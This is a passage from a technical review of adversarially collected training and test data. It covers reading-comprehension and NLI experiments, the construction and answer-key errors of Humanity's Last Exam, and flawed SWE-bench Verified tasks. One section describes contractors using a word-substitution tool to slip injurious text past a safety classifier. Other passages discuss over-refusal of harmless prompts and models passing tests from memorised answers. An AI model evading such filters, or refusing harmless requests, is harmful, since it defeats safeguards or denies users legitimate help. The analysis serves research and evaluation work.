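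The 12 outside datasets are also only proxies for ordinary use. Sugawara and colleagues point out that the MRQA collection combines datasets that differ in task format and collection method. A loss on most of them shows that the damage isn't confined to one kind of text, but not how much accuracy the users of a particular system would lose.

Whether adversarial training raises overall accuracy depends on what users ask. If it gains g points on hard inputs and loses l points on ordinary ones, overall accuracy rises only when hard inputs make up more than l/(g+l) of use. *Models in the Loop* reports a 0.7-point loss on SQuAD and a 5.9-point gain on questions written against BERT. If those scores held in use, the threshold would be 11%. With the same gain but a loss of 11.6 points, the size of BERT's on BioASQ, the threshold would be 66%, and few systems receive that many questions of the kind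 people write to defeat a model.

The experiment also used older models. BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa had to train on thousands of labelled examples before they could do the task at all, so a shift in those examples could change most of what they learned about it. A current large language model can answer questions about a passage without such training, and a few thousand adversarial questions might change its behaviour less, or in a different direction. A limited search of preprints from June 2024 onwards found no repeat of the experiment with current large language models. The BioASQ loss is therefore evidence of what adversarial collection can do to a training set, but it is a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect today.

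## Training experiments with stronger models, more rounds and mixed data

In the randomized experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, writers faced a fixed adversary for a single round, and each training set came entirely from one group of writers. Developers can also use a weaker or stronger adversary, retrain it and collect more examples, or add the new examples to a standard training set. The last of these seems to matter most for accuracy on standard data.

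### The strength of the adversary

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues collected 10,000 training questions against each of three adversary models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. BiDAF, an older design without pretraining, answered 65.5% of SQuAD's validation questions exactly right, compared with 82.7% for BERT and 86.9% for RoBERTa. The researchers then trained new copies of the models on each set and, for comparison, on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages, so neither the number of questions nor the choice of passages could explain a difference.

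They tested the models on SQuAD and on NaturalQuestions, which is closer to a sample of ordinary use because it consists of questions people typed into Google. The scores are F1, averaged over ten training runs.

| Source of the 10,000 training questions | BERT on SQuAD | BERT on NaturalQuestions | RoBERTa on SQuAD | RoBERTa on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.7 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 62.8 |
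| Written against BiDAF | 80.6 | 69.8 | 80.0 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.7 | 65.7 | 75.1 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 71.7 | 62.4 | 72.1 | 61.6 |

Models trained on the questions written against BiDAF scored only two or three points lower on SQuAD than models trained on SQuAD itself. On NaturalQuestions, which neither group had trained on, the models trained on the BiDAF questions did slightly better. Scores fell on both tests when the training questions were written against stronger models.

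The selection formula predicts such a decline because a more accurate adversary can make the selected questions differ more from ordinary ones. Bartolo and colleagues also read 100 questions from each dataset and found that questions written against stronger adversaries more often required outside knowledge or several steps of inference.

Wrong answers in the training data may have contributed too. The question check covered only the validation and test sets, where it rejected 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. The training sets therefore probably kept a similar share of doubtful questions.

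These results are compatible with the less favourable ones from the randomized experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, who used BERT and ELECTRA as adversaries, both stronger than BiDAF. When Bartolo and colleagues used BERT as the adversary, adversarial training lowered the SQuAD scores by seven or eight points. On NaturalQuestions, it lowered BERT's score by 2.5 points and raised RoBERTa's by 0.8. Bartolo and colleagues also took their standard questions from SQuAD, which had different writers and instructions. Some of the benefit of the BiDAF questions may therefore have come from the new writers, who had passed a screening test and been told to avoid the passage's wording. Random assignment rules out that explanation in the Kaushik experiment.

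Questions written against a weak model can still be useful for training a stronger one. On questions written against RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model scored 22.1 after training on SQuAD, 39.9 after training on questions written against the weaker BiDAF, and 41.0 after training on questions written against RoBERTa. Training on 10,000 BiDAF questions alone would give nearly all of the improvement on hard questions that the RoBERTa set gives, with about a quarter of the drop in SQuAD performance.

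The model being trained also has to be able to learn from the data. BiDAF's SQuAD score fell from 54.3 to about 20 after training on any of the adversarial sets, and it did not improve on the questions written to make it fail.

### Adding adversarial data to a standard training set

The drop in SQuAD performance disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the adversarial questions to SQuAD's full training set of 87,599 questions. The RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD plus the RoBERTa questions did slightly better on SQuAD than one trained on SQuAD alone. It also scored 45.9 on questions written against RoBERTa, compared with 41.0 for the model trained only on such questions. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that the SQuAD questions kept the model from overfitting to peculiarities of the adversarial set.

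Nie and colleagues found similar results with Adversarial NLI. Writers received a passage and a target label, and wrote a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, to match the label. If the model predicted the intended label, the writer tried again, up to a limit. Three rounds produced 162,865 training examples.

Nie and colleagues combined these with SNLI and MNLI, two standard datasets for the same task with about 943,000 examples in total. In one comparison, they kept the total constant by replacing one standard example with each adversarial example they added. The table below gives RoBERTa's scores on standard tests from both projects, with F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for MNLI.

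| Training data that includes adversarial examples | Adversarial share | Standard test | Score with standard training only | Score with adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD plus questions written against RoBERTa | 10% | SQuAD | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| SQuAD plus all three adversarial sets | 26% | SQuAD | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| SNLI and MNLI with some examples replaced | 17% | MNLI | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Questions written against RoBERTa only | 100% | SQuAD | 82.8 | 72.1 |
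| Adversarial NLI only | 100% | MNLI | 90.8 | 86.3 |

None of the mixtures did measurable harm. In the comparison shown here, replacing standard examples with adversarial ones changed the standard scores by at most 0.1 points, a difference that chance could easily produce on tests of about 10,000 examples. Nie and colleagues nevertheless say that the replacement improves those scores. Both models trained on adversarial data alone did worse, although the one trained on Adversarial NLI also had less than a fifth as much data as its comparison model.

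That mixture contained fewer difficult examples than the 17% share suggests. Nie and colleagues kept training examples that the adversary had answered correctly, and these made up about 81% of what the writers produced. Examples the adversary got wrong were therefore only about 3% of the mixture. In the SQuAD mixtures, by contrast, a model had answered each adversarial question incorrectly.

Mixing worked less well for BERT. When Nie and colleagues added all three rounds of adversarial data to its training set, its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.9% on SNLI and from 86.7% to 85.6% on MNLI. These drops are small and could be partly due to chance, but they are a reason to test a mixture on the model that will be trained on it.

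The gains from adversarial data were also uneven. Nie and colleagues ran RoBERTa on stress tests that other researchers had written to probe particular weaknesses. Adding Adversarial NLI to the training data raised the model's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but left its scores on negation and word overlap almost unchanged. The people who wrote the adversarial examples often used numbers, which featured in 38% of a sample from the first round and 32% of a sample from the second. As in the randomized experiment, adversarial data helped most on tests that resembled it.

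### More rounds

Nie and colleagues changed the adversary and the amount of data from round to round and added new kinds of text in the third round, so their results can't isolate the effect of running more rounds. To isolate that effect, Wallace and colleagues chose ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and had three groups of workers write statements that either followed from a paragraph or didn't. One group saw no model, one worked against a fixed model, and the third worked against a model that the researchers retrained after each round on everything the group had written so far.

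Each group wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds. Other workers then checked the labels. Wallace and colleagues kept the statements with agreed labels, whether or not they had fooled the model, which left about 7,000 statements per group.

For the first four rounds, the standard statements made the best training data. Their benefit then levelled off, and both adversarial sets overtook them. By the end, the model trained on data from the updated-adversary group was 84.4% accurate, about five and a half percentage points higher than the model trained on standard data, and made 26% fewer errors. Data from the fixed-adversary group produced a smaller but still statistically significant gain.

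Writers facing the updated model couldn't rely on the same weaknesses throughout. Their statements were longer and more varied than the standard ones, and the labels were harder to guess without the paragraph. A model that saw only the statement guessed 75.4% of the labels correctly in the standard data and 69.7% in the updated-adversary data. The figure for the fixed-adversary data was similar, at 69.3%, so retraining can't explain this part of the improvement.

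The adversarial data also helped ALBERT, a model that had not served as an adversary. Its accuracy was 83.1% after training on the standard data, 84.6% with the fixed-adversary data and 85.8% with the updated-adversary data. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors with the updated-adversary data than with the standard data, compared with 26% fewer for the type of model the writers had faced. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as a standard one, but Wallace and colleagues judged a smaller number of them to be better value.

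However, eight experts wrote the test about the same ten paragraphs, without a model present, and deliberately covered many kinds of inference, so it was not a sample of ordinary use. People averaged 93.2% on it. Varied training data has an advantage on a test like this, where unusual kinds of inference count for more than they might in practice. The standard data might have compared better on real inputs if most of them were of a few familiar kinds.

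The improvement did not extend beyond those paragraphs either. Wallace and colleagues tested the final models on part of MNLI and on HANS, a test designed to detect models that judge sentence pairs by the words they share. All three models did about as well as each other and as the model they started from. Each paragraph had roughly 700 training statements by then, so the experiment best represents a narrow application for which developers can collect a lot of data.

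It is unclear how large a training set must be before adversarial data helps more than standard data. In *Models in the Loop*, adversarial data had an advantage with only 2,000 questions, and Bartolo and colleagues expected that advantage to matter most for small training sets. Wallace and colleagues instead found that standard data did better when the training set was small. But their model had already trained on large standard datasets for the task, while the question-answering model in *Models in the Loop* had not. The tasks and the number of passages also differed, and neither experiment shows which of these differences matters.

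### What the theory adds about repeated rounds

Shirali and colleagues proved that three rounds can sharply reduce a model's errors and that progress may then stall. The gains Wallace and colleagues saw after the fourth round don't contradict this. The theory assumes unlimited data in every round, whereas each group in the experiment added only about 350 usable statements per round. The theory also applies to a vote among the models from all the rounds, while Wallace and colleagues tested a single model trained on the accumulated data.

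The error level at which training is proven to stall in the worst case, ε²/8, is also much too low to explain the errors that remained after 20 rounds. If each model's error rate ε on its own training distribution were 15%, that level would be about 0.3%. The best model trained on the updated-adversary data had an error rate of 15.6% on the expert test.

The theory is more useful for explaining how a model can get worse at ordinary examples as rounds accumulate. If training always produced a perfect model for its own data, no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, and a vote among three would always be right. Real training leaves some errors, and these can fall on examples that an earlier model handled correctly. If standard data makes up a share s of the training distribution and the model's overall error rate is at most ε, its error rate on standard data can be as high as ε/s.

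The theory gives the original data and each batch of failures equal weight, so by the twentieth model the original data makes up only 5% of the mixture. A model with an overall error rate of 1% could then get up to 20% of the original examples wrong. If the original data made up 90% of the mixture, the model could get at most 1.1% of them wrong. A model that learns both kinds of example equally well will do much better than these limits, but developers should still keep the original data's share from shrinking with every round.

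When the starting data differs from the data of interest, the upper bound on error after three rounds rises from order ε² to order ε² + εd. Here d is the largest difference between the two distributions in how often any two candidate models disagree. With ε at 1% and d at 10%, εd is ten times ε².

Running more rounds in the same way may not make up for a poor start. In 100 runs that Shirali and colleagues simulated on small photographs, those with relatively high error early on tended to keep relatively high error. A more elaborate design runs the three-round process three times, with each repetition building on the failures of the earlier ones, and then combines the three resulting votes in a final vote. This improves the guarantee to order ε³ when the starting data is close enough to the data of interest, but it requires nine models and much more coordination. Shirali and colleagues doubt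 that adding further levels of repetition would be practical.

### Training on what a filter leaves

Adversarial filtering can supply training data without anyone writing new examples, but it throws away most of the standard ones. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues tested this approach on three tasks in *Generalized but not Robust?* (2022). They used the AFLite filter to keep only the hardest 10% of each training set. For question answering, they adapted the method to remove questions whose answers a model could guess from the passage alone.

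The table gives accuracy, or exact match for question answering. "Original test" means test examples from the same source as the training data, and "outside tests" is the average score on datasets from other sources.

| Task | Original test, full data | Original test, filtered data | Outside tests, full data | Outside tests, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 89.6 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
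| Question answering | 63.8 | 49.6 | 32.9 | 21.4 |
| Recognising digits | 98.4 | 95.3 | 46.0 | 33.7 |

Filtering lowered the score on the original test in every task and improved the outside scores only for language inference. That gain came entirely from HANS, where the average over its three parts rose from 46.1% to 59.6%. The average over the other seven outside tests stayed at 68.4%. The filter had apparently removed many examples in which shared words gave away the answer, and HANS measures how much a model relies on that clue. Filtering is therefore useful if a model has this weakness, but it isn't a general improvement.

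Much of the loss on the digit task probably came from having less data. Gokhale and colleagues also compared filtered and randomly chosen training sets of equal size, from 10% to 100% of the data. Across that range, models trained on the filtered sets did only about 3% worse on the outside tests.

The reduction in training data probably explains less of the loss on the language tasks, where the models had been pretrained. In *Beat the AI*, cutting the SQuAD training set by nearly nine-tenths, to 10,000 questions, lowered BERT's exact-match score on SQuAD by about five points, from 74.8% to 69.4%. Gokhale and colleagues trained BERT for question answering on a different dataset, and its score fell 14 points when filtering removed a similar share of the data. The choice of examples therefore seems to have lowered the score more than the reduction in their number did.

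Adding ordinary data worked better. When Gokhale and colleagues combined their original question-answering data with five other datasets, the average score on outside test sets rose from 32.9% to 42.7%, and the score on the original test set rose by 1.3 points. Part of the gain came from having more data, but a team that wants a model to handle unfamiliar questions should consider adding more varied data before paying people to fool a model.

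### How much standard data to keep

The experiments don't establish a universal ratio of adversarial to standard data. RoBERTa was not harmed when 10% to 26% of its training data was adversarial, and training on adversarial data alone hurt performance, but the experiments didn't cover the range between. The safe share also depends on whether the two kinds of data conflict. Adding difficult examples need not make a model worse at easy ones if one model can answer both correctly, but when the same input has different labels in the two sets, the model's answer can match only one of them.

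Contested inputs create that conflict. Suppose a standard set of 100,000 examples includes 1,000 copies of an input on which annotators split 70/30, so 700 copies have the majority label and 300 have the minority label. A developer runs an adversary on further examples from the same source and adds the ones it gets wrong to the training set. If the adversary always gives the majority answer, every added copy of this input has the minority label. After filtering about 133,000 further examples, the developer will have added 400 of these copies, and the two labels will be equally common.

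If the adversary fails on 10% of all examples, those 133,000 examples yield about 13,300 failures, or 12% of the combined training set. Beyond that share, the model should start to learn the minority answer. The limit falls as the adversary improves, to 6% for one that fails on 5% of examples. The calculation applies only to contested inputs and to filtering from the same pool, which may be why the SQuAD mixtures could contain more adversarial data without harm. It gives developers a reason to check annotator agreement before deciding how much adversarial data to add.

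### A safety filter under attack

Mixing data also matters in safety training, where a model can become harder to attack but block more harmless material. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, using a program that continued short stories. A language model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier rejected sentences that introduced an injury to a character.

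Ziegler and colleagues trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 story excerpts. They then paid contractors to find injuries that it missed, and used GPT-3 to paraphrase some of the contractors' examples. They also built a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's injury score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The final training set contained 18,910 adversarial examples, or 11%. Ziegler and colleagues removed an equal number of ordinary examples, so the set stayed the same size.

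Adversarial training made little difference on ordinary inputs. In a new sample of 100,033 excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and the first and final classifiers each missed two of them. The classifier blocked 25.5% of harmless excerpts before adversarial training and 24.5% after it. However, with only two misses, the true miss rate could be from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so a substantial change in either direction could have gone undetected even in a sample this large.

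The final classifier was clearly harder to attack. Contractors working without the tool took 44 minutes on average to find an injury it missed, up from 20 minutes for the first version. With the tool, they took 26 minutes, up from 13, which would still do little to stop a determined attacker. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that adversarial training left some old weaknesses in place but created few new ones.

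False alarms also did unusually little harm in this setting. When the classifier blocked a harmless sentence, the program could propose another, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones. A user whose harmless request is refused by a chat assistant gets no such replacement, so an assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use, however well it resisted attacks.

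The adversarial examples may have helped keep false alarms from rising. Contractors submitted excerpts that they believed described an injury, but labellers often disagreed, and many of the paraphrases no longer described one. As a result, only about a third of the adversarial training examples had the label "injurious". The classifier therefore trained on many harmless excerpts that closely resembled harmful ones.

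A chat model trained to refuse a collection of attacks would not get that contrast from the attacks alone. For example, if role-play appeared mainly in prompts that it should refuse, the model could learn to refuse role-play in general. Adding ordinary prompts would help only to the extent that they included role-play. Harmless prompts written to look like attacks would address the problem more directly. The experiment by Ziegler and colleagues used a small classifier and a single mixture, so developers can't infer from it what proportions a current chat model needs. They would have to train on several mixtures and measure, for each one, how often attacks succeed and how often the model refuses harmless requests.

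## Audits of adversarially selected datasets: content, difficulty and label errors

Training experiments measure how adversarial data affects a model, but they don't show what the data contains. A careful reader can list the kinds of question in a finished dataset and count the label errors. To tell how much the adversary affected the mix of questions or the number of errors, the reader also needs comparable questions written without an adversary.

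### The reasoning in Adversarial NLI

*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) is an unusually thorough audit. One linguist spent several hundred hours annotating all 3,200 sentence pairs in the dataset's development sets, which developers use to check a model before the final test. A second expert annotated some of the same pairs, and Williams and colleagues describe their agreement as relatively high.

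The linguist tagged pairs by the kinds of reasoning a person needs to reach the recorded label. A pair that mentioned a date was tagged "numerical" only if the date affected the answer. The scheme had 40 tags, and a pair could have several, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Share of pairs (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical: counting, dates, ages | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
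| Basic: negation, comparison, cause and effect | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Reference: who or what a word refers to | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Tricky: wordplay, implied meaning, word order | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| Reasoning from outside facts or plausibility | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| Recorded label judged wrong | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The share of numerical pairs halved over the three rounds. Williams and colleagues suggest that retraining could be the cause. If the first adversary is bad with numbers, the first round's data will contain many numerical pairs. A later adversary trained on this data should handle numbers better, so writers will fool it with them less often.

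The timing only partly fits this explanation. The second adversary had already trained on the first round's data, yet the numerical share fell by only 2.3 points in the second round, which could be chance with about 1,000 pairs per round. The large drop came in the third round, when the passages began to come from several kinds of text instead of only Wikipedia, whose biographies are full of dates. Comparing only the Wikipedia pairs across rounds would help separate the effect of the adversary's training from that of the new sources.

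The development sets also leave out the writers' failed attempts, which are needed to tell whether a change in the sets' content came from the writers or the model. Suppose a quarter of all attempts depend on numbers, and these fool the model twice as often as the rest, so they make up 40% of the successes. If retraining makes them no more likely to fool the model than other attempts, their share falls to 25%, even though the writers are doing what they did before.

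These figures also do not show how Adversarial NLI differs from a standard dataset. Someone would have to tag a dataset such as MNLI in the same way to make that comparison, and Williams and colleagues hoped that others would apply their scheme to more datasets. Kaushik and colleagues could compare question types in adversarial and standard data because they had randomly assigned some people to write questions without a model.

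The linguist rejected only 2% to 3% of the labels, although label errors should be more common among examples that a model appears to get wrong. The rate is probably low because human checkers had already rejected many such examples. The linguist also had to explain each recorded label, and knowing the label may have made the linguist more willing to accept it.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

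*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial selection in which experts wrote the questions and newer models were the adversaries. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organized the exam after leading models scored above 90% on older tests. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes and a chance at co-authorship.

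The organizers ran each question through GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also ran text-only questions through two other versions of o1. A question with a short exact answer advanced only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, they allowed one model to be right, since it might have guessed.

Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of these stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested improvements. They narrowed the pool to about 6,000 candidates, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper. The organizers and a group of trained reviewers chose the final questions. The public exam has 2,500 questions, and the organizers keep others private.

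Reviewers had instructions to mark down easy questions that happened to defeat the models and questions that were hard only because they needed a calculator, so model errors were not the only basis for selection. But the organizers didn't expect reviewers to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a research-level question.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and the humanities and social sciences 9%. The organizers deliberately emphasized mathematics, so its large share doesn't show that models were especially weak at it. To see which subjects the filter favoured, they would need to compare the questions that stumped the models with the other 57,000 or so attempts.

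### What the scores measure

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%, although all four had been used to filter out questions that models could answer. Phan and colleagues explain that models answer inconsistently, so a model may correctly answer a question it got wrong during selection. They warn that small changes in scores near zero aren't strong evidence of progress.

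A calculation supports the warning. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam, and each has at least five options. Guessing at random on these and leaving every other question blank would give an expected score of at most 4.8%. Three of the four adversaries scored lower than 4.8%.

Randomness in a model's answers also matters. The organizers used the least random setting for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but o1 didn't offer that setting. Some of o1's lead may therefore have come from questions it had failed by chance during selection.

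Later models score well above this range. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) reports a top score of 18.6% on the text-only questions in April 2025. The table below shows scores on the full exam with their 95% margins of error. The last two are from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard.

| Model | Helped select the questions | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 ± 0.6 |
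| o1 | Yes | 8.0 ± 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6 ± 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3 ± 1.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | 46.1 ± 2.0 |
| Top score, autumn 2026 | No | 54.8 ± 1.9 |

These scores support the argument that a test built to defeat old models can still measure new ones. GPT-4o's score is low by design because the questions were chosen after it failed them, but GPT-5's failures played no part in the selection. A rise from 3% to 55% is also far too large to come from chance variation between runs. Newer models can answer many questions that defeated the older ones, unless they learned the answers in training.

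That exception is a real possibility, because the questions have been public since early 2025. The *Nature* paper lists later models separately for this reason. Scores on the private questions could help show how much of the improvement comes from exposure to the public ones, but Scale Labs doesn't currently report those scores.

Even without any exposure, 54.8% would not be the model's accuracy on expert questions in general. Suppose all 70,000 attempts were separate questions, the exam were a random draw from the 13,000 that the older models got wrong, and the new model could answer the other 57,000, each of which some older model had answered. Its accuracy on the whole pool would then be (57,000 + 0.548 × 13,000) / 70,000, or about 92%. None of these assumptions is quite true, since contributors could, for example, revise a question and try again, and reviewers chose which questions to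 keep. But the calculation shows how far a score on the selected questions can be from accuracy on the pool they came from.

The exam would also miss some kinds of decline. If a new model lost the ability to answer questions that GPT-4o and o1 could both answer, its score would hardly change, because the filter had removed nearly all of those questions. The exam measures progress on problems that older models couldn't solve, so developers need a standard test to check that a new model can still solve the problems that older models could.

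### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Errors in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam made little difference when models scored 3%, but they matter more as scores rise. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, conducted with one of its agents and independent experts.

According to the summary of the results in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the contradicted answers as "incorrect or misleading". This wording is appropriately looser than "wrong", because a published paper can also be mistaken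 or apply to different conditions.

Ríos attributes the problem to the rule that leading models had to fail each question. Under this rule, contributors could be fairly careful and still produce a set with many errors. Suppose 15% of the 13,000 questions that the models failed had wrong answers, and none of the other attempts did. Then about 2,000 of the 70,000 attempts, or one in 36, would have had wrong answers.

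The organizers reported lower figures than FutureHouse. They had experts from leading American universities audit 300 questions, removed or revised questions with problems like those the experts found, and then audited another 300. Each question's contributor could answer any objection to it. Phan and colleagues put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public exam. If the second sample was random, the margin of error was about plus or minus four percentage points.

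For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the organizers found a rate of about 18%. It rose to 25% when they counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, a rule they say is close to FutureHouse's approach. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how they counted objections. The subject also matters, so FutureHouse's 29% can't be applied to an exam that is mostly about other subjects.

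Counting a question as flawed whenever any reviewer objects overstates the number of flawed questions if reviewers make mistakes. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound questions, independently of one another, about 14% of sound questions will receive at least one objection. Phan and colleagues also describe cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer.

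The organizers' method has the opposite weakness, because contributors had prizes and co-authorship at stake and may be better at defending a wrong answer than a reviewer is at refuting it. Some questions also rely on the contributor's own experiments, which an outsider can't easily check. Phan and colleagues treat this as a reason to be cautious about audits, but it also makes the answers themselves less certain. The true error rate in these subjects could be above or below 18%.

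It is also unclear how much of the problem is specific to adversarial selection. Phan and colleagues say that other difficult expert tests have similar rates of disagreement. A fair comparison would need questions from the same contributors that are equally hard for people but were not filtered with a model.

If the answer key were wrong for all of the 15.4%, a perfect model would score about 85%. These wrong keys would also account for about a third of the best model's remaining failures, assuming it never gave the same wrong answer as the key. A difference of a few points between two leading models could then depend on which one matched the key's wrong answers more often.

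### The corrected version

The organizers responded to such problems with HLE-Rolling, a separate version of the exam that they update as people report errors. Scale Labs announced a new release on September 17, 2026, after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The announcement doesn't include an error rate for that release.

The release also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Correcting answers should raise a good model's score, while removing easy questions should lower it, so a change in score between the two versions can't be attributed to either change alone. If the organizers judged a question easy because current models could answer it, they also filtered the exam a second time, against stronger models. This could again raise the proportion of uncorrected errors. Anyone who reports a score on HLE-Rolling should state the date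 of the version, and the organizers could show the effect of their corrections by scoring a few models before and after making only those corrections.

### Auditing only the questions a model fails

An audit can introduce its own selection by examining only failures, as in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified, which was not collected adversarially, contains 500 tasks in which a model repairs a real bug and must pass tests it can't see. In 2024, software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, to find 500 that seemed fair.

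For the new audit, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions. One task's tests required a function name, `get_annotation`, that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for more than the description specified. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics function, but the tests also checked the fixes for two other bugs. A further 5.1% of tasks had other flaws.

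The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks with unfair tests are exactly the ones a good model is likely to fail. The audited tasks are 27.6% of the benchmark. If u is the share of flawed tasks among the other 362, the overall share is

0.276 × 59.4% + 0.724 × u = 16.4% + 0.724u

If none of the tasks o3 reliably solved were flawed, the overall share of flawed tasks would be 16.4%. If 5% of them were flawed, it would be 20%. It would reach 59.4% only if flaws were as common among those tasks as among the ones o3 didn't reliably solve.

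Reliable success doesn't prove that a task is sound, though. Lenient tests can accept a repair that doesn't work, and an audit of failures will rarely find such tests. A model can also pass an unfair test because it has seen the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't, and the approximate software version that introduced it.

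This makes the benchmark's upper limit hard to interpret. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%, while the best score at the time was 80.9%. But some models had solved tasks they shouldn't have been able to solve, so a gain below that limit could come from memory instead of skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

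A team that audits only failures and then removes the flawed tasks will also tend to raise the score of the model whose failures it examined, because it removes undeserved failures but keeps undeserved passes. To avoid this, the team could also review a random sample of the solved tasks, say 100 of the 362, and use the result to estimate u. The reviewers shouldn't know which tasks the model solved.

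### Telling an error from a disagreement

The organizers' 15.4% is a rate of expert disagreement. It doesn't directly estimate the share of wrong answers, because it may include both wrong answers and disputed questions. An answer is wrong if competent people would give it up after seeing the relevant evidence, whereas a question is disputed if they would still give different answers after seeing the same evidence.

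In the annotation scheme for Adversarial NLI, the linguist used the tag "error" for labels that seemed wrong and a separate tag, "ambiguous", for pairs that could reasonably have more than one label. In one ambiguous pair, the passage describes *Henry V* as a 2012 television film, and the statement is that *Henry V* is seven years old this year. Whether that is true depends on the date, so a reader who doesn't know it could defend more than one label.

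Adding a date could repair that pair, and naming the function in the description could repair the coding task. Such missing information is worth separating from lasting disagreement, which no rewording will remove. For example, some multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam require choosing the most plausible option, and experts may weigh the same evidence differently.

An audit can separate these cases if several qualified people first answer the question independently, without seeing the recorded answer or the model's. If they agree on a different answer from the recorded one, the recorded answer is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, they should explain their answers, share their sources and say what information they would need to be sure, then answer again. If a forgotten paper or a missing date resolves the disagreement, the auditors can correct the recorded answer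 or the question's wording. If the disagreement remains, they should record the question as contested.

The contributor should take part only after the others have answered independently, because the contributor may know something they don't but also has a reason to defend the answer key. Someone with no stake in the question should make the final decision.

Small panels can mistake a disagreement for a label error. Suppose 70% of experts favour one answer, 30% favour another, and the key contains the minority answer. Three independent experts would all reject the key 34% of the time, and five would do so 17% of the time. Adversarial selection favours items whose key is a minority answer, so unanimous rejection by three experts is weaker evidence of an error in an adversarial set than in a standard one.

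Auditors can correct or remove a wrong answer, but removing every contested question would make the subject look more settled than it is. They can instead keep the full range of expert answers to contested questions and score those questions separately, for instance by checking whether a model recognizes that more than one answer is defensible.

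## Model rankings on adversarial and standard test sets

Even with a perfect answer key, an adversarial test may rank models differently from a standard one. The earlier example with two imaginary models showed that the ranking can depend entirely on which of them is the adversary. Experiments with real models suggest that rankings are most likely to change when the adversary is about as strong as the models being compared. Models that are clearly stronger than the adversary tend to keep their order.

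### How AFLite filters a test set

Phang and colleagues filtered four tests with 18 different adversaries and compared the resulting model rankings. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. None of the four was built with an adversary, so each full test could serve as the standard for comparison.

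The filter was AFLite, which its inventors had applied to training and test data together. Phang and colleagues changed it so that the test examples had no influence on the filter. On MNLI it works as follows:

1. Train the adversary on 10% of the training examples, then use it to convert every training and test example into a list of numbers, called a representation.
2. Pick 50,000 training examples at random and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the representation. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
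3. Have each classifier predict the labels of all the test examples and of the training examples it hasn't seen. An example's predictability score is the share of these predictions that match its recorded label.
4. Remove every test example with a score of at least 0.75. Remove training examples above the same threshold too, starting with the most predictable, up to a limit of 10,000.
5. Repeat from step 2 with what is left, and stop when a round removes fewer than 10,000 training examples or the training set reaches a preset minimum size.

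A test example therefore survives if more than a quarter of the simple classifiers get it wrong in every round, even if the adversary itself answered it correctly. A simple classifier can't reliably predict the surviving examples' labels from the adversary's representation.

In most cases, the first round alone removed more than half of the test. Phang and colleagues then trained all 18 models separately on the full training data and scored each on every filtered test.

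### Lower scores and unstable ranks

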